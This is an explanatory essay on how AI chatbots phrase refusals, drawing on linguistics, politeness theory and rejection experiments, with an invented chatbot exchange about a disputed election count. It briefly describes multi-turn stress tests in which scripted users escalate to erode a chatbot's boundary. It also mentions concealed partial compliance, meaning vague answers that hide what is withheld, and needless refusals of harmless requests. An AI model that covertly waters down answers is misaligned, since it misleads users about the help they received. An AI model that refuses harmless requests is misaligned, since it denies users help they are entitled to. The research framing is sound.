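# How to decline in conversation: the effects of terse, repeated refusals and the civil alternatives open to an AI system

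## What declining involves, and what it means for a refusal to fail

In the study of chatbots, a refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of what the user asked for. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Their developers train them to turn down some requests, such as those for instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. Chatbots also decline for practical reasons, for example because the model cannot open a file the user mentioned or because the company running the service has limited it to questions about its own products. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier classifications of refusals mostly deal with what triggers them. Researchers have given less attention to wording, although two replies that withhold the same thing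 can affect the reader quite differently.

### Three acts of declining

A system can decline to do a task, to discuss a subject, or to continue the conversation at all. People often call all three "refusing", but they differ in how much the user can still do afterwards.

When an AI system declines a request, the user can still discuss the topic. Someone who is refused a speech against a new bridge toll can ask who proposed the toll, what it would raise, or what its opponents argue. OpenAI relied on this distinction between request and topic in February 2025, when it published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company barred models from giving detailed instructions for building a bomb but encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, on the principle that no idea is inherently off limits as long as the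 model does no significant harm.

Closing a topic goes further, because the system stops discussing one subject while staying available for others. The user who wanted the speech can no longer get the history of the toll either. Withholding an opinion looks similar but is much narrower. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, its developer Anthropic asks the model to be reticent by default about its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, but leaves it free to go through the general arguments. The model declines only one task there, giving its own view.

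Ending a conversation means preventing the user from sending any more messages in it. This takes a mechanism as well as words, because if a chatbot only writes that the conversation is over, the user can still send a message and get a reply. In August 2025 Anthropic described such a mechanism, which it had given to its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Once the model uses it, the user cannot add to that conversation but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic meant it as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive exchanges, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, though a user may also ask for it.

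The short stock replies don't distinguish between these acts. If the system answers the request for a speech with "I can't help with that", the user has to guess whether it objects to the speech or to any discussion of the toll. A user who guesses wrongly may give up on questions the system would have answered.

### The forms a refusal can take

Suppose a user asks how to get into their sister's email account. A system that will not help can still choose how to reply.

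| Form | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines and gives no reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because the account is hers and she hasn't agreed." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers another topic or another kind of help | "I can't help with that, but I can show you how to protect your own account." |
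| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out the part withheld | "Email services usually let an owner back in through a backup address or a phone number." |
| Statement of disagreement | Says briefly and honestly that the speaker holds a different view, with or without a reason | When the user adds that sisters have no right to secrets: "I don't agree. Her letters are her own." |

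Researchers use different names for a bare refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, call it a "direct refusal", and Li and colleagues call it a "bare non-compliance". It is close to what Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, call a "baseline" denial. Li and colleagues told the people who sorted their data to ignore phrases like "As an AI", which sound like a reason but don't give one, so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counts as bare. They also mention an even barer refusal, in which a safety filter blocks the request and returns an error message without any sentence from the model.

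Li and colleagues divide explained refusals into those based on capacity (the model lacks the tool or the knowledge), policy (its rules forbid the act) and ethics (the act is harmful, improper or illegal). A model that cites its guidelines assigns responsibility for the refusal to the company that wrote them, whereas one that cites harm treats the judgement as its own. Actual replies mix these reasons. When the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested how models handle political requests, Claude Opus 4 objected in one reply that materials criticising governments could put people at risk and that such work lay outside its appropriate role. Li and colleagues classify mixed replies by the reason closest to the words of refusal, which makes the counting consistent, but a reader may well remember a different reason.

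A refusal can give an ethical reason without reproaching the user. "I can't help with content that humiliates someone" describes a kind of content, whereas "What you're asking for is cruel" is a moralising refusal, one that tells the user that the request, or the user, is wrong.

Redirection is more useful when the reply includes the help instead of only offering it. "Is there something else I can do for you?" is a fairly empty offer. If a system declines to break into an account but explains how users can secure their own, it has already done something useful. Li and colleagues record the two separately, as an alternative offered and an alternative executed.

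Partial compliance can be open or concealed. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative, stays deliberately vague or incomplete, and contains no statement of refusal. The user may never learn that anything is missing. Under Claude's constitution, a model should avoid giving a watered-down answer without telling the user why. The model may keep its reasons to itself, but Anthropic wants it to be plain that it is not helping. Adding a sentence such as "I'm leaving out the steps themselves" would meet that requirement, and the reply would then no longer fit Zheng and colleagues' definition. Li and colleagues define partial compliance differently, as delivering a recognisable part of what the user requested, and they count general information on a safer subject as an executed alternative. The two groups' results about "partial compliance" therefore do not describe the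 same replies.

Unlike the other forms, which respond to a request, a statement of disagreement responds to a claim. Some requests contain a claim. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, gives the example "Name Earth's two moons", where a direct answer would spread a falsehood and a flat "I cannot assist with this" would be absurd. The sensible reply is that Earth has only one moon. On contested matters, a speaker can similarly disagree in a sentence without taking on the whole argument.

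### An invented conversation in two versions

In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot about her town's last mayoral election. A hand recount of every ballot had confirmed the result. "The mayor's people rigged the count," she writes. "Admit it." After the chatbot replies, she writes, "Come on, everybody here knows they rigged it." Her third message is "I'm asking you one more time. Did they rig it?"

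In version A the chatbot answers each of the three messages with the same sentence: "I'd rather not discuss that."

In version B, it answers the first message: "I don't agree that anyone rigged the count, because a hand recount of every ballot gave the same result. I have nothing to add on that question, but I can help you find the recount report or write to the town for its election records." When she presses a second and third time, it replies that its answer has not changed and that it can still help with the report or the letter, without arguing the point again.

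Both versions close a topic without ending the conversation. In Version A, the system gives a bare refusal three times. The wording expresses only reluctance, so the woman cannot tell whether the system is unable to talk about the election, has been told not to, or has a view it is withholding. In Version B, the system says it disagrees, gives a reason, explicitly closes the topic and redirects the conversation.

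The two versions therefore differ in several ways, including that version A repeats itself word for word. If people reacted differently to them, that alone would not show which difference was responsible. Version B also has a drawback that version A avoids. It enters the dispute and gives the woman something to challenge, such as who carried out the recount and who appointed them. Version B suits this case partly because her claim is factual. If she had asked the chatbot to agree that abortion is wrong, a model following Anthropic's default of reticence could have closed the topic and offered other help, but it could not have said that it disagreed.

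### Four tests of failure

To say that a refusal "went badly" can mean at least four things.

A refusal can fail by making the user feel bad. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate their reactions on seven-point scales right after reading each reply. They asked about frustration (feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed) separately from disturbance (feeling bothered, hurt or distressed). The separation is useful because annoyance at being refused passes sooner than the impression of having been treated as a suspect, and a refusal could easily cause one without the other.

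A refusal can also fail by making the user think poorly of the system. Wester and colleagues collected ratings of usefulness, appropriateness and relevance alongside frustration. A user can be irritated by a refusal and still judge it correct, just as a driver can resent a parking fine and still consider it fair. Satisfaction, a common measure, can reflect both feeling and judgement. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports it separately for refusals, genuine answers and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A low score for a refusal may reflect disappointment at getting no answer or disapproval of how the system handled the request, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

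A refusal can also be judged by what the user does next. People may drop the subject, repeat or reword the request, become angry or abusive, or leave. A persistent user is someone who keeps asking after a refusal or continues to be abusive. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to use the model in future, but a stated intention is still an opinion about the system, and people do not always act on it. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Silence after a refusal may mean acceptance or resignation. A user who leaves may have lost interest or may be taking the same request to a competitor's chatbot. Rewording may be an attempt to get round the refusal or an honest effort to clear up a misunderstanding.

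The last test is whether the boundary holds, meaning that the system still withholds at the end what it withheld at the start. A model can announce a refusal and then supply the thing anyway, so Li and colleagues judge compliance by what the model delivers. Testing the boundary also usually takes several turns. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for whether chatbots reinforce parasocial behaviour (one-sided attachment of the kind that fans form to celebrities), uses a simulated user told to keep escalating no matter what the chatbot replies. The simulated user may briefly acknowledge the chatbot's concern but must then return to the attempt, perhaps from another angle. A run counts as blocked only when the chatbot has declined clearly and repeatedly and the simulated user has no realistic move left. It counts as conceded only when the chatbot gives way and does not take the concession back. A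 chatbot can hold its boundary and keep talking under these rules, because *CoMPASS* accepts both outright shutdowns and "engaged refusal", in which the chatbot continues thoughtfully and rejects only the move at issue.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, built a simulated user that progresses more slowly, through five stages that each last about a fifth of the conversation. The simulated user tentatively raises a morally difficult situation, begins to shrug off responsibility, grows angry or contemptuous, challenges the assistant directly, and finally restates its position with weary finality. This pacing can expose a boundary that erodes gradually, which a single hostile prompt would miss. However, neither simulation can show what real people do after a refusal, because both are scripted to persist when a person might have let the matter go after the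 first reply.

A refusal can pass one of these tests and fail another. In version A the chatbot never discusses the election, so the boundary holds, and it would hold even if the woman ended the evening furious. If the chatbot had given in at her third message and agreed that the count was crooked, the boundary would have failed, though she might have been delighted. She might also drop the subject after version A's first reply and think less of the system from then on without ever mentioning it. In a log of the conversation, that would look like success.

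None of the four tests measures whether the system should have declined at all, either. A gracious refusal of a harmless request still deprives the user of help for no good reason.

### How chatbots learn from human judgements

How a chatbot declines depends largely on its training. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of instructions with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Next they collect human judgements, typically by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, that tends to give higher scores to the replies people preferred. The chatbot then generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This last step is called reinforcement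 learning from human feedback. Deng and colleagues describe it, together with instruction tuning, as the standard way to shape how these models behave.

A chatbot will tend to apologise if the people who compare its replies like apologies, and it will lecture less if they mark down refusals that lecture. Developers also train on written principles, and Anthropic describes its constitution as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. A comparison of two replies mostly captures a judgement made on the spot, often by someone other than the user who needed the help. What that user did later in the conversation affects the score only if the developer collected that information.

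## Theories of conversation: why an unexplained no is heard as hostile

In version A of the invented exchange, the chatbot tells the woman three times, "I'd rather not discuss that." The sentence is mildly polite, yet many people would find it cold, and colder each time. Several theories from linguistics, sociology and philosophy help to explain why. They are based on conversations between people, mostly spoken, so they can only suggest how a user will take a chatbot's refusal.

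### The usual shape of a refusal

Conversation analysts study recordings of everyday talk to find out how speakers fit their turns together. Much of that talk comes in pairs, such as a question and its answer, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. The sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described the rule for these "adjacency pairs" in *Opening up Closings* (1973). Once a speaker has recognisably finished the first part, they should stop and someone else should produce a second part of the matching type.

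Anita Pomerantz and John Heritage, writing separately in 1984, explained how acceptances and refusals differ in form, a pattern analysts call preference organisation. An acceptance usually comes at once and in few words. A refusal usually comes late, after a "well" or an "um", with some softening and an account, the speaker's reason for not doing what the other person wanted. "Preferred" describes the form of the reply, not anybody's wishes, so someone who dreads a party can still accept the invitation in the preferred form ("Sure, what time?").

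A fast, plain no therefore sounds like the way people usually accept, and listeners notice that the delay and the reason are missing. CARLA's *Refusals*, a guide from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, says that delay probably shows that the speaker has a good reason and may imply that they would have agreed if they could. Without the delay and the reason, the listener has no evidence of that goodwill and may assume the speaker had none.

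People usually hesitate before disagreeing, but Pomerantz found that this pattern reverses after someone criticises themselves. The kind reply to "I'm hopeless at this" is a prompt "No, you're not", and hesitation hurts. If a user writes "I'm a terrible mother", a chatbot that replies "I'd rather not discuss that" comes close to agreeing with her.

The woman's "Admit it" calls for agreement. In version A the chatbot neither agrees nor disagrees, and it doesn't explain why. In version B it disagrees in its first three words, which is more abrupt than most people would be. A neighbour might have begun, "Well, I know it looked odd, but..." But version B gives the reason immediately, so it keeps the most informative part of how people disagree and drops the hesitation. Hesitation would mean little in a text chat anyway, because a delay may just mean the system is busy, whereas a pause on the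 telephone can warn of a refusal.

### What a reason gives the listener

An account tells the listener what stands in the way, and people use that information. People who meet a refusal, or sense one coming, often change their request instead of repeating it. Davidson (1984), in *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals*, examined how speakers respond to potential or actual rejection with such revisions. A host might say "Come to dinner on Friday", hear a pause, and add "or just for a drink, if you're busy." The host has guessed what was wrong with the first offer and given the guest a second chance to accept.

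After an unexplained no, the requester can only guess at the reason. The woman's later messages could be revisions based on such guesses, though they also look like plain persistence. With "Come on, everybody here knows they rigged it", she adds support for her claim, in case the chatbot refused for lack of it. With "Did they rig it?" she asks a question instead of demanding an admission, in case the demand was the problem. Because the chatbot repeats its sentence, she cannot tell whether either change helped, and she has no particular reason to stop at three attempts.

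Giving a reason can also lead to further attempts. Someone who says "I have no car that evening" is likely to hear "I'll collect you." A user told that his sister hasn't agreed to let him into her email account may then claim that she has. In version B the woman can question the recount. A reason is more likely to settle the matter if the requester cannot remove the obstacle by changing a detail. "I never do business with friends", one of CARLA's examples, leaves little to negotiate because it covers every version of the request.

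An account also assigns blame. Li and colleagues, drawing on older work in sociology and psychology, observe that speakers who say they are unable to comply take the blame themselves, whereas those who appeal to norms place it on the requester. A moralising refusal may therefore offend even when its reason is good, because the reason is also an accusation. So the theory of accounts does not imply that any explanation is better than none.

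### Face and the weight of a refusal

Preference organisation describes what speakers do, and politeness theory suggests why they do it. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) proposed a universal model after detailed study of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The model centres on face, the self-image a person claims in company. Positive face is the wish to be valued, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. A refusal threatens both, since it turns down something the requester hoped for and gets in the way of what they planned to do.

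People who are about to threaten someone's face can choose how openly to do it. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates the options with a request about washing-up. The speaker can put it baldly ("Wash the dishes"), stress closeness ("How about washing the dishes for us?") or respect the other's freedom ("Could you do the dishes?"). Brown and Levinson call the appeal to closeness positive politeness and the respect for freedom negative politeness. The speaker can also drop a hint about clean dishes, or leave the matter alone. The heavier the threat, the more careful the choice should be, and Brown and Levinson gave a formula for the weight:

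W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R ranks how much the act imposes in that culture.

Brown and Levinson attached no numbers to these terms. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, scored D and P from 0 to 3. R ran from 1 to 3 because Hoebe held that every utterance imposes a little. Hoebe also scored the politeness of what speakers said, with 1 for a bald remark, 4 for positive politeness, 5 for a mixture of positive and negative, 6 for negative politeness and 9 for a hint. The table applies the weight scales to a refusal to discuss the town's election, with an illustrative R of 2. The chatbot appears twice because it is unclear who has power over whom.

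| | A close friend declines | A chatbot declines, and the user counts as its boss | A chatbot declines, and the user has no power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, distance | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| P, hearer's power over speaker | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R, imposition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W, weight | 2 | 7 | 5 |

With a weight of 2, the friend can refuse almost baldly, for example by saying "Oh, not the election again." The chatbot should take much more care on either view of its position. If it writes "I won't discuss that", its politeness score is 1.

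The user can also work backwards from the score. With R at 2, the weight is at least 2, even between equals who are very close. A bald no from a stranger suggests something unflattering: that the speaker thinks the request trivial, claims a familiarity or rank the hearer never granted, or does not care about giving offence.

"I'd rather not discuss that" is harder to score. A strict coder could call it bald because it gives no reason or apology, while a lenient one could count "I'd rather" as negative politeness and score it 6, which would make version A's first reply about as polite as the formula requires. The same words would get the same score the third time, so the formula doesn't explain the effect of repetition.

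Softening a refusal also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that speakers who apologise or explain protect the hearer but lose some face themselves, and that suggestions and offers impose on the hearer's freedom. When the chatbot in version B offers to find the recount report, it is being helpful, but it also hints that the woman ought to read it.

Hoebe tested the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, comparing each character's expected politeness in a scene with the average politeness of what the character said. The two correlated at 0.85, but this overstates how well the formula fits, because Hoebe first multiplied both numbers by the character's count of utterances, and a shared multiplier raises a correlation by itself. Expected and observed politeness differed significantly across the whole set and in scenes with one to nine utterances, but not in longer scenes, where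 bald remarks and hints average out. The group with the longest scenes had only eleven cases. A chatbot's refusal is usually a sentence or two, which resembles the short scenes where the formula did worst.

O'Driscoll (2007), in *What's in an FTA?*, rejects the formula after closely examining one moment in one encounter. He argues that no act is inherently face-threatening. He calls the severity of a threat a product of how much it changes someone's face and how salient face is at the time, both of which are ultimately settled by the participants' reactions. If "product" means multiplication, a refusal poses almost no threat when nobody's face is at issue, whereas Hoebe's version of the sum can never fall below 1. Multiplication fits some ordinary cases better, since someone converting a batch of photographs may not care how an error message is worded, while someone who has just confided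 something shameful may care a great deal about how a refusal is worded.

### The moves people use to say no

In 1990, Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published a classification of refusals that many later researchers adopted and that CARLA reproduces. The classification separates direct refusals, such as "No" or "I can't", from indirect ones, and lists additions that can accompany either, such as thanks, sympathy or a positive remark about the request. Many of the ways people refuse would be dishonest coming from a chatbot.

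| Move | Example between people | The same move by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't" or "I won't" | Honest if it picks the true one |
| Regret | "I'm sorry" | Conventional, though any feeling behind it is doubtful |
| Reason | "I have a headache" | Honest only if it is the real reason |
| Alternative | "Why don't you ask someone else?" | Honest if the alternative exists |
| Promise | "I'll do it next time" | Usually false, and it encourages the user to return |
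| Postponement | "I'll think about it" | False if nothing happens between messages |
| Criticism | "Who do you think you are?" | A moralising refusal |

The list also shows that indirect refusals can be rude, since it classes insults, guilt trips and walking away as indirect. In version A the chatbot makes only one move, a direct statement that it is unwilling. In version B it makes several moves but does not apologise, and it has little to apologise for.

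People often spread these moves over a sequence. In CARLA's example, a boss asks an employee to stay until about nine in the evening. The employee first expresses willingness, then says "I can't", apologises, mentions having plans without saying what they are, and finally repeats that they can't stay. A short explanation can be enough without details, which matters to a developer who does not want a refusal to reveal how its safeguards work.

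### What a word-for-word repetition implies

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in lectures in 1967 that people in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating. He expressed this as maxims of quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When a speaker plainly departs from a maxim, listeners look for an unstated meaning, which Grice called an implicature, that would make the remark cooperative. For example, if a teacher's reference for a job applicant praises only her punctuality, the employer infers that the teacher had nothing better to report.

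The chatbot's first reply in version A contains less information than the woman needs, so she looks for an explanation. She could conclude that it knows the count was crooked and isn't allowed to admit it. She has accused someone and demanded an admission, and in public life "no comment" often sounds like a confession. A reply the developer meant to be neutral could therefore strengthen her belief that the count was crooked.

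The second reply adds no information. The woman has offered a new argument, and the chatbot has answered as if she had written nothing. By the third message she has asked a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot sends the same sentence again. People seldom repeat themselves word for word by accident, so between people an exact repetition implies something like "I have stopped listening to you" or "You will get nothing else however long you go on." In version B the chatbot states outright that its answer has not changed, so she does not have to infer from apparent indifference that the answer is final.

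Grice's reasoning depends on a speaker who means something by the words. If the woman decides that a filter is pasting in fixed text, she has no speaker's intention to work out, and the repetition may seem mechanical. She may then ask what the company intended, and her irritation will be directed at the company instead.

Grice's principle also helps to explain why softening works. As Dimitrova-Galaczi recounts, Brown and Levinson held that people depart from efficient talk for a reason, such as concern for face. An apology adds words but no facts, and the listener can see that the speaker took the trouble to add them. People don't expect this effort in urgent or purely practical talk. Hoebe coded a character's shout of "Hey, taxi!" as bald because it was the most effective thing to say. Similarly, a chatbot that replies "I can't open this file type" may seem efficient, while one that replies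 "I can't discuss this" may seem curt.

### Closing takes two people

Declining also raises the problem of how to end the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks pointed out that the ordinary rules of turn-taking contain no stopping point, because whenever one speaker finishes, another may start. If one person just goes quiet, the others read anger, brusqueness or pique into the silence. People solve this by ending the conversation together. One says goodbye and the other says it back, which shows that the second person understood the proposal to end and agreed to it. A speaker who says goodbye and leaves no room for a reply also sounds angry.

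Goodbyes need preparation. A speaker might say only "O.K." or "We-ell", passing up a turn and giving the other person a chance to mention anything else. If the other person also passes, the closing has begun. The first such opening can take a while to appear, and in one 85-page transcript, Schegloff and Sacks found it on page 20. Speakers may also cite the other person's interests, as when callers say they don't want to tie up the phone. "I gotta go" is blunter because it can interrupt a topic and doesn't invite anything further.

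Speakers close topics in similar ways, for instance when one asks "Okay?" and the other answers "Alright." But trying to close a topic at the wrong moment looks like embarrassment or "avoiding the issue". In version A the chatbot closes the topic immediately after the woman raises it, which is about the worst moment to do so. In version B it first responds to her claim, then declines to say more ("I have nothing to add on that question") and suggests something else to discuss.

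Even so, the closing in version B is one-sided, because she has not agreed to it. Schegloff and Sacks note that when the person who started a conversation does not go along with the other's attempt to close it, they may be dissatisfied with how the topic was resolved. Users normally start conversations with chatbots, so a second message after a refusal may be an ordinary sign that the topic is unfinished, not harassment. The chatbot could ask "Shall we leave it there?", but announcing the close is more honest, though less sociable, because the question would offer her a choice the chatbot was not going to respect.

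In chat software, a user can also close the window without a goodbye and leave no one waiting, but a chatbot ordinarily has to answer every message. Each repeated refusal therefore gives the user another turn in which to press. The mechanism that Anthropic gave its models ends the exchange, but it amounts to a goodbye the user can't answer. The model's earlier attempts at redirection can at least serve as the advance notice people normally give one another before ending a conversation.

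### Where the theories may not hold

Researchers have strongly disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory of politeness is universal. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews work on Japanese that describes politeness as less a matter of choosing a strategy than of acknowledging one's place, a principle called *wakimae*, or discernment. Even "Today is Saturday" requires a choice among verb forms that express different relationships between the speakers. A Japanese refusal that gives no reason, and so is bare by the definition used here, can therefore still show respect through its grammar. Scholars of Chinese have raised similar objections, and work on Igbo, a language of Nigeria, describes face as belonging more to the group than to the individual. Several researchers place strategy and social convention on a continuum and find some of both in every language. On that view, speakers of all languages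 could need to manage refusals, even though the proper wording varies widely.

Expectations about persistence also vary. In some places a polite guest declines food twice and accepts the third offer, so a host who took the first no as final would misunderstand the guest. Someone with those habits may press a chatbot after a refusal without being hostile.

Softening can also make a refusal hard to recognise. CARLA's list includes vague acceptances that function as refusals, along with hedges such as "I'm not sure." These work well enough between people who share the convention, but a user who doesn't share it may take "I'm not sure I'm the best one to discuss that" as modesty and ask again. Applying preference organisation mechanically would mean adding more delay and hedging, which could weaken the refusal. The employee's answer to the boss avoids this problem because it includes an unmistakable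 "I can't" along with the courtesies.

The largest uncertainty is whether people hold machines to these norms. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people rated a computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating, as if to spare its feelings. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in a study published in 2023 and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggested that the effect might apply only to new technology. It is therefore unclear whether people treat chatbots this way, since chatbots are newer and reply in fluent sentences. The audit by Li and colleagues does not settle the question, because it classifies what 16 models wrote and does not measure how users reacted.

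### Predictions that experiments could check

An experimenter who changed one feature of a refusal at a time could check the following predictions.

- People will rate a bare refusal as ruder than an explained refusal that withholds the same thing. If face is the cause, the gap will be wider for personal matters than for routine ones such as file formats.
- Users will reword their requests more often after a bare refusal than after a reason they cannot change. A reason that names a removable obstacle will draw new requests designed to get round it.
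- A second reply that repeats the first exactly will annoy people more than a reworded reply with the same content, or a statement that the answer has not changed.
- After "I'd rather not discuss that", more people will believe that the chatbot privately agrees with the accusation, or is concealing something, than after a statement of disagreement.
- Users will return to a closed topic less often if the chatbot responded to their point before closing it.
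- A softened refusal that never states the no will leave more users expecting help later. Adding a plain "I won't do this" will correct the expectation and leave most of the courtesy intact.
- If people apply conversational norms only to something they regard as a speaker, identical words will offend them less under the label "automated filter" than under a chatbot's name.

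## Experiments on people refusing people

Theories of conversation suggest why a bare refusal sounds hostile, but not how much it hurts or for how long. Psychologists have tried to measure both. In their experiments, people are refused a date, a flat or a place at lunch, get no answer to a direct question, or hear why a decision at work went against them. Hardly any of these experiments compare a bare refusal with an explained refusal of the same request, so they provide mostly indirect evidence about the mayoral conversation.

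Several of the researchers report their results as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### A clear no, a vague no and silence

Freedman, Williams and Beer (2016), in *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion*, sort ways of turning someone down by how clearly the refuser communicates: saying no outright (explicit rejection), giving a mixed message such as "Yeah that sounds good, let me think about it" (ambiguous rejection), or ignoring the request (ostracism). Their "responsive theory of social exclusion" predicts that an outright no does the least damage to both sides.

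The prediction is based on four needs that exclusion threatens: belonging, self-esteem, control, and the sense that one's existence matters to others. A clear no still denies the request, but it shows the other person that they are worth answering and lets them decide what to do next. After a vague answer, they may wait for a yes that never comes, then feel betrayed. The refuser may also have to keep refusing until the other person understands.

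The theory is a set of hypotheses whose support comes from related research. Rejected job applicants, for example, prefer a clear letter to no letter. In a study of unrequited love, people thought worst of those who had turned them down ambiguously. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people in cultures that value interdependence may find an outright no too direct.

Version A does better by this standard than its coldness suggests. "I'd rather not discuss that" is a clear no of about the right length. Freedman and colleagues suspect that a very short rejection makes the refuser seem callous and a very long one condescending, so they suggest matching the length of the request. The woman writes a sentence or two each time, and the chatbot writes one.

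Version A offers no alternative. Companies that mention one when they turn people down lose less goodwill, but Freedman and colleagues expect this to work in personal life only if the offer is sincere and the other person can take it up. Someone who cannot add a friend to a lunch group can suggest lunch on another day, but "I hope we can still be friends" may be useless to a heartbroken ex-partner. Version B's offer to find the recount report is sincere if the chatbot can find it, but it may not feel like much of an offer to the woman if she distrusts every official document.

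Telari, Pancani and Riva (2025), in *The phantom pain of ghosting*, compared a clear no with silence over several days. Adults aged 18 to 35, nearly all of them Italian, chatted for 15 minutes a day on the messaging service Telegram with a partner who they thought was another volunteer but who was working with the researchers. On the fourth day the partner stopped replying, carried on as usual, or wrote "I am not interested in talking with you anymore." Forty-six people completed a six-day version of the study and 90 completed a nine-day version.

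After either ending, people immediately felt more confused and more excluded than on the day before, and reported a greater threat to the four needs. Over the following days the threat faded among those who had received the message, but it stayed high to the end of both studies among those who had met silence. The message was no gentler than silence at first. In the shorter study it caused more guilt than silence did on the day itself, and in the longer one it immediately made people want to be alone. The message groups were small, with 13 people in the first study and 30 in the second. Nobody received an explanation beyond lack of interest, so the results support a nearly bare refusal over silence but don't show what a fuller reason would have added.

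People may also behave differently after silence than after a clear no. Dolan (2025), in *Psychologists simulate ghosting—and reveal why it's so damaging*, describes another study in which ghosting, or vanishing without explanation, hurt about as much as outright rejection but left people pursuing contact. Pancani and colleagues (2022) surveyed 176 people for *Relationship dissolution strategies* and found more hostile intentions after outright rejection than after ghosting. Developers could therefore draw different lessons from this comparison, depending on whether they want fewer repeated requests or fewer insults.

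Park and Klein found in *Ghosting* (2024) that people who cut off contact without explanation care more about the other person's well-being than that person realises. A terse refusal could cause a similar misunderstanding, since a user who reads only "I can't help with that" can't tell that the developer was worried about the user's safety.

### A rejection with a message and without one

*When Silence is Not Golden* (Rudert, Hales and colleagues, 2017) came closer to comparing bare and explained refusals. People in an online game applied for a flat by writing a short message to its fictitious residents, who always said no. A bare rejection read "Kim has rejected your request. Kim did not send a message."

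In the larger of two experiments with this game, 249 Americans each received two or four rejections. For most, the last rejection came with a friendly, neutral or hostile message. The hostile message told applicants that the writer disliked them. Immediately afterwards, the groups' ratings of their needs, mood and pain did not differ detectably. The applicants then unscrambled words for a minute and rated their feelings again. The table gives those later ratings and how friendly the applicants had judged the residents. All the scales run to nine, and higher scores are better.

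| Message with the last rejection | Friendliness of the residents | Satisfaction of the four needs | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 4.15 | 4.70 |
| Friendly | 4.23 | 4.95 | 5.30 |
| Neutral | 3.09 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| Hostile | 1.04 | 4.97 | 5.72 |

Applicants who received any of the three messages had, on average, higher satisfaction of needs (*d* = 0.39) and better mood (*d* = 0.37) than those who received none. They thought the hostile residents less friendly than the silent ones, yet recovered better from the hostile message than from silence. Rudert and colleagues conclude that acknowledgement matters in itself, because even an insult shows that somebody noticed the applicant. They also considered whether the messages helped by making the decision clearer, but applicants who received the neutral message, the least clear of the three, had the highest satisfaction of needs.

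The finding is less solid than it looks in the table. When Rudert and colleagues analysed needs, mood and pain together across both rounds of ratings, the friendly message had no significant overall effect. They found a benefit only when they analysed the second round separately. The message also helped applicants much less after two rejections than after four. Those rejected four times averaged 5.61 for needs, while those rejected twice averaged 4.24, hardly better than people who received no message. With only two residents, one yes would have won the flat, so the kind words may have drawn attention to how close the applicant had come.

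The notice about Kim is more like a safety filter's error message than version A's first reply, which at least addresses the woman in a sentence. By the third identical sentence, that difference is fairly small. The hostile message also shows why a researcher needs more than one test of failure, since one who measured only mood would have recommended the hostile message.

In the other experiment, 140 people each applied for two flats. They received three bare rejections for one flat and four rejections for the other, three bare and one with a friendly message. They felt less hurt by the four than by the three (5.03 against 5.53 on a nine-point scale). The friendly message thanked the applicant, paid a compliment, apologised, gave a reason (the writer hoped for someone who shared an interest) and wished the applicant luck. We can't tell from the result which of these helped.

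### Whether to apologise

Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) studied apologies separately in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*. Apologizing did not soften a rejection in any of their experiments, and in several it made the rejection worse.

The researchers first asked people to write a "good way of saying no" to someone called Taylor, who wanted to join a lunch group, go on a date, become friends after a party, or share a flat for another year. Of the 1,096 usable replies, 39% contained an apology. Small teams of judges then rated how hurt they would feel in Taylor's place. Apologetic replies scored as more hurtful in the lunch case (*d* = 0.47) and the flat case (*d* = 0.40), but not clearly so in the party case and not at all in the date case. The pooled effect was 0.35. The writers chose whether to apologise, so the apologetic replies may have differed in other ways.

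The laboratory experiments removed that problem. A student met someone who seemed to be another participant, who then said, "No. I don't want to work with you." In half the sessions the refuser added "I'm sorry" after the "No." The student later chose how much hot sauce the refuser, who was known to dislike spicy food, would have to eat, which psychologists use as a measure of aggression. Among 135 students, those who heard the apology served an average of 5.8 grams and the others 3.2 (*d* = 0.35). In a repeat with 236 students, the averages were 9.1 and 5.8 grams (*d* = 0.23), a difference just short of statistical significance. Freedman and colleagues had excluded three enormous servings from the repeat, two of them by students who heard no apology, so the exclusions probably widened the gap. The two experiments combined showed a statistically significant effect (*d* = 0.27).

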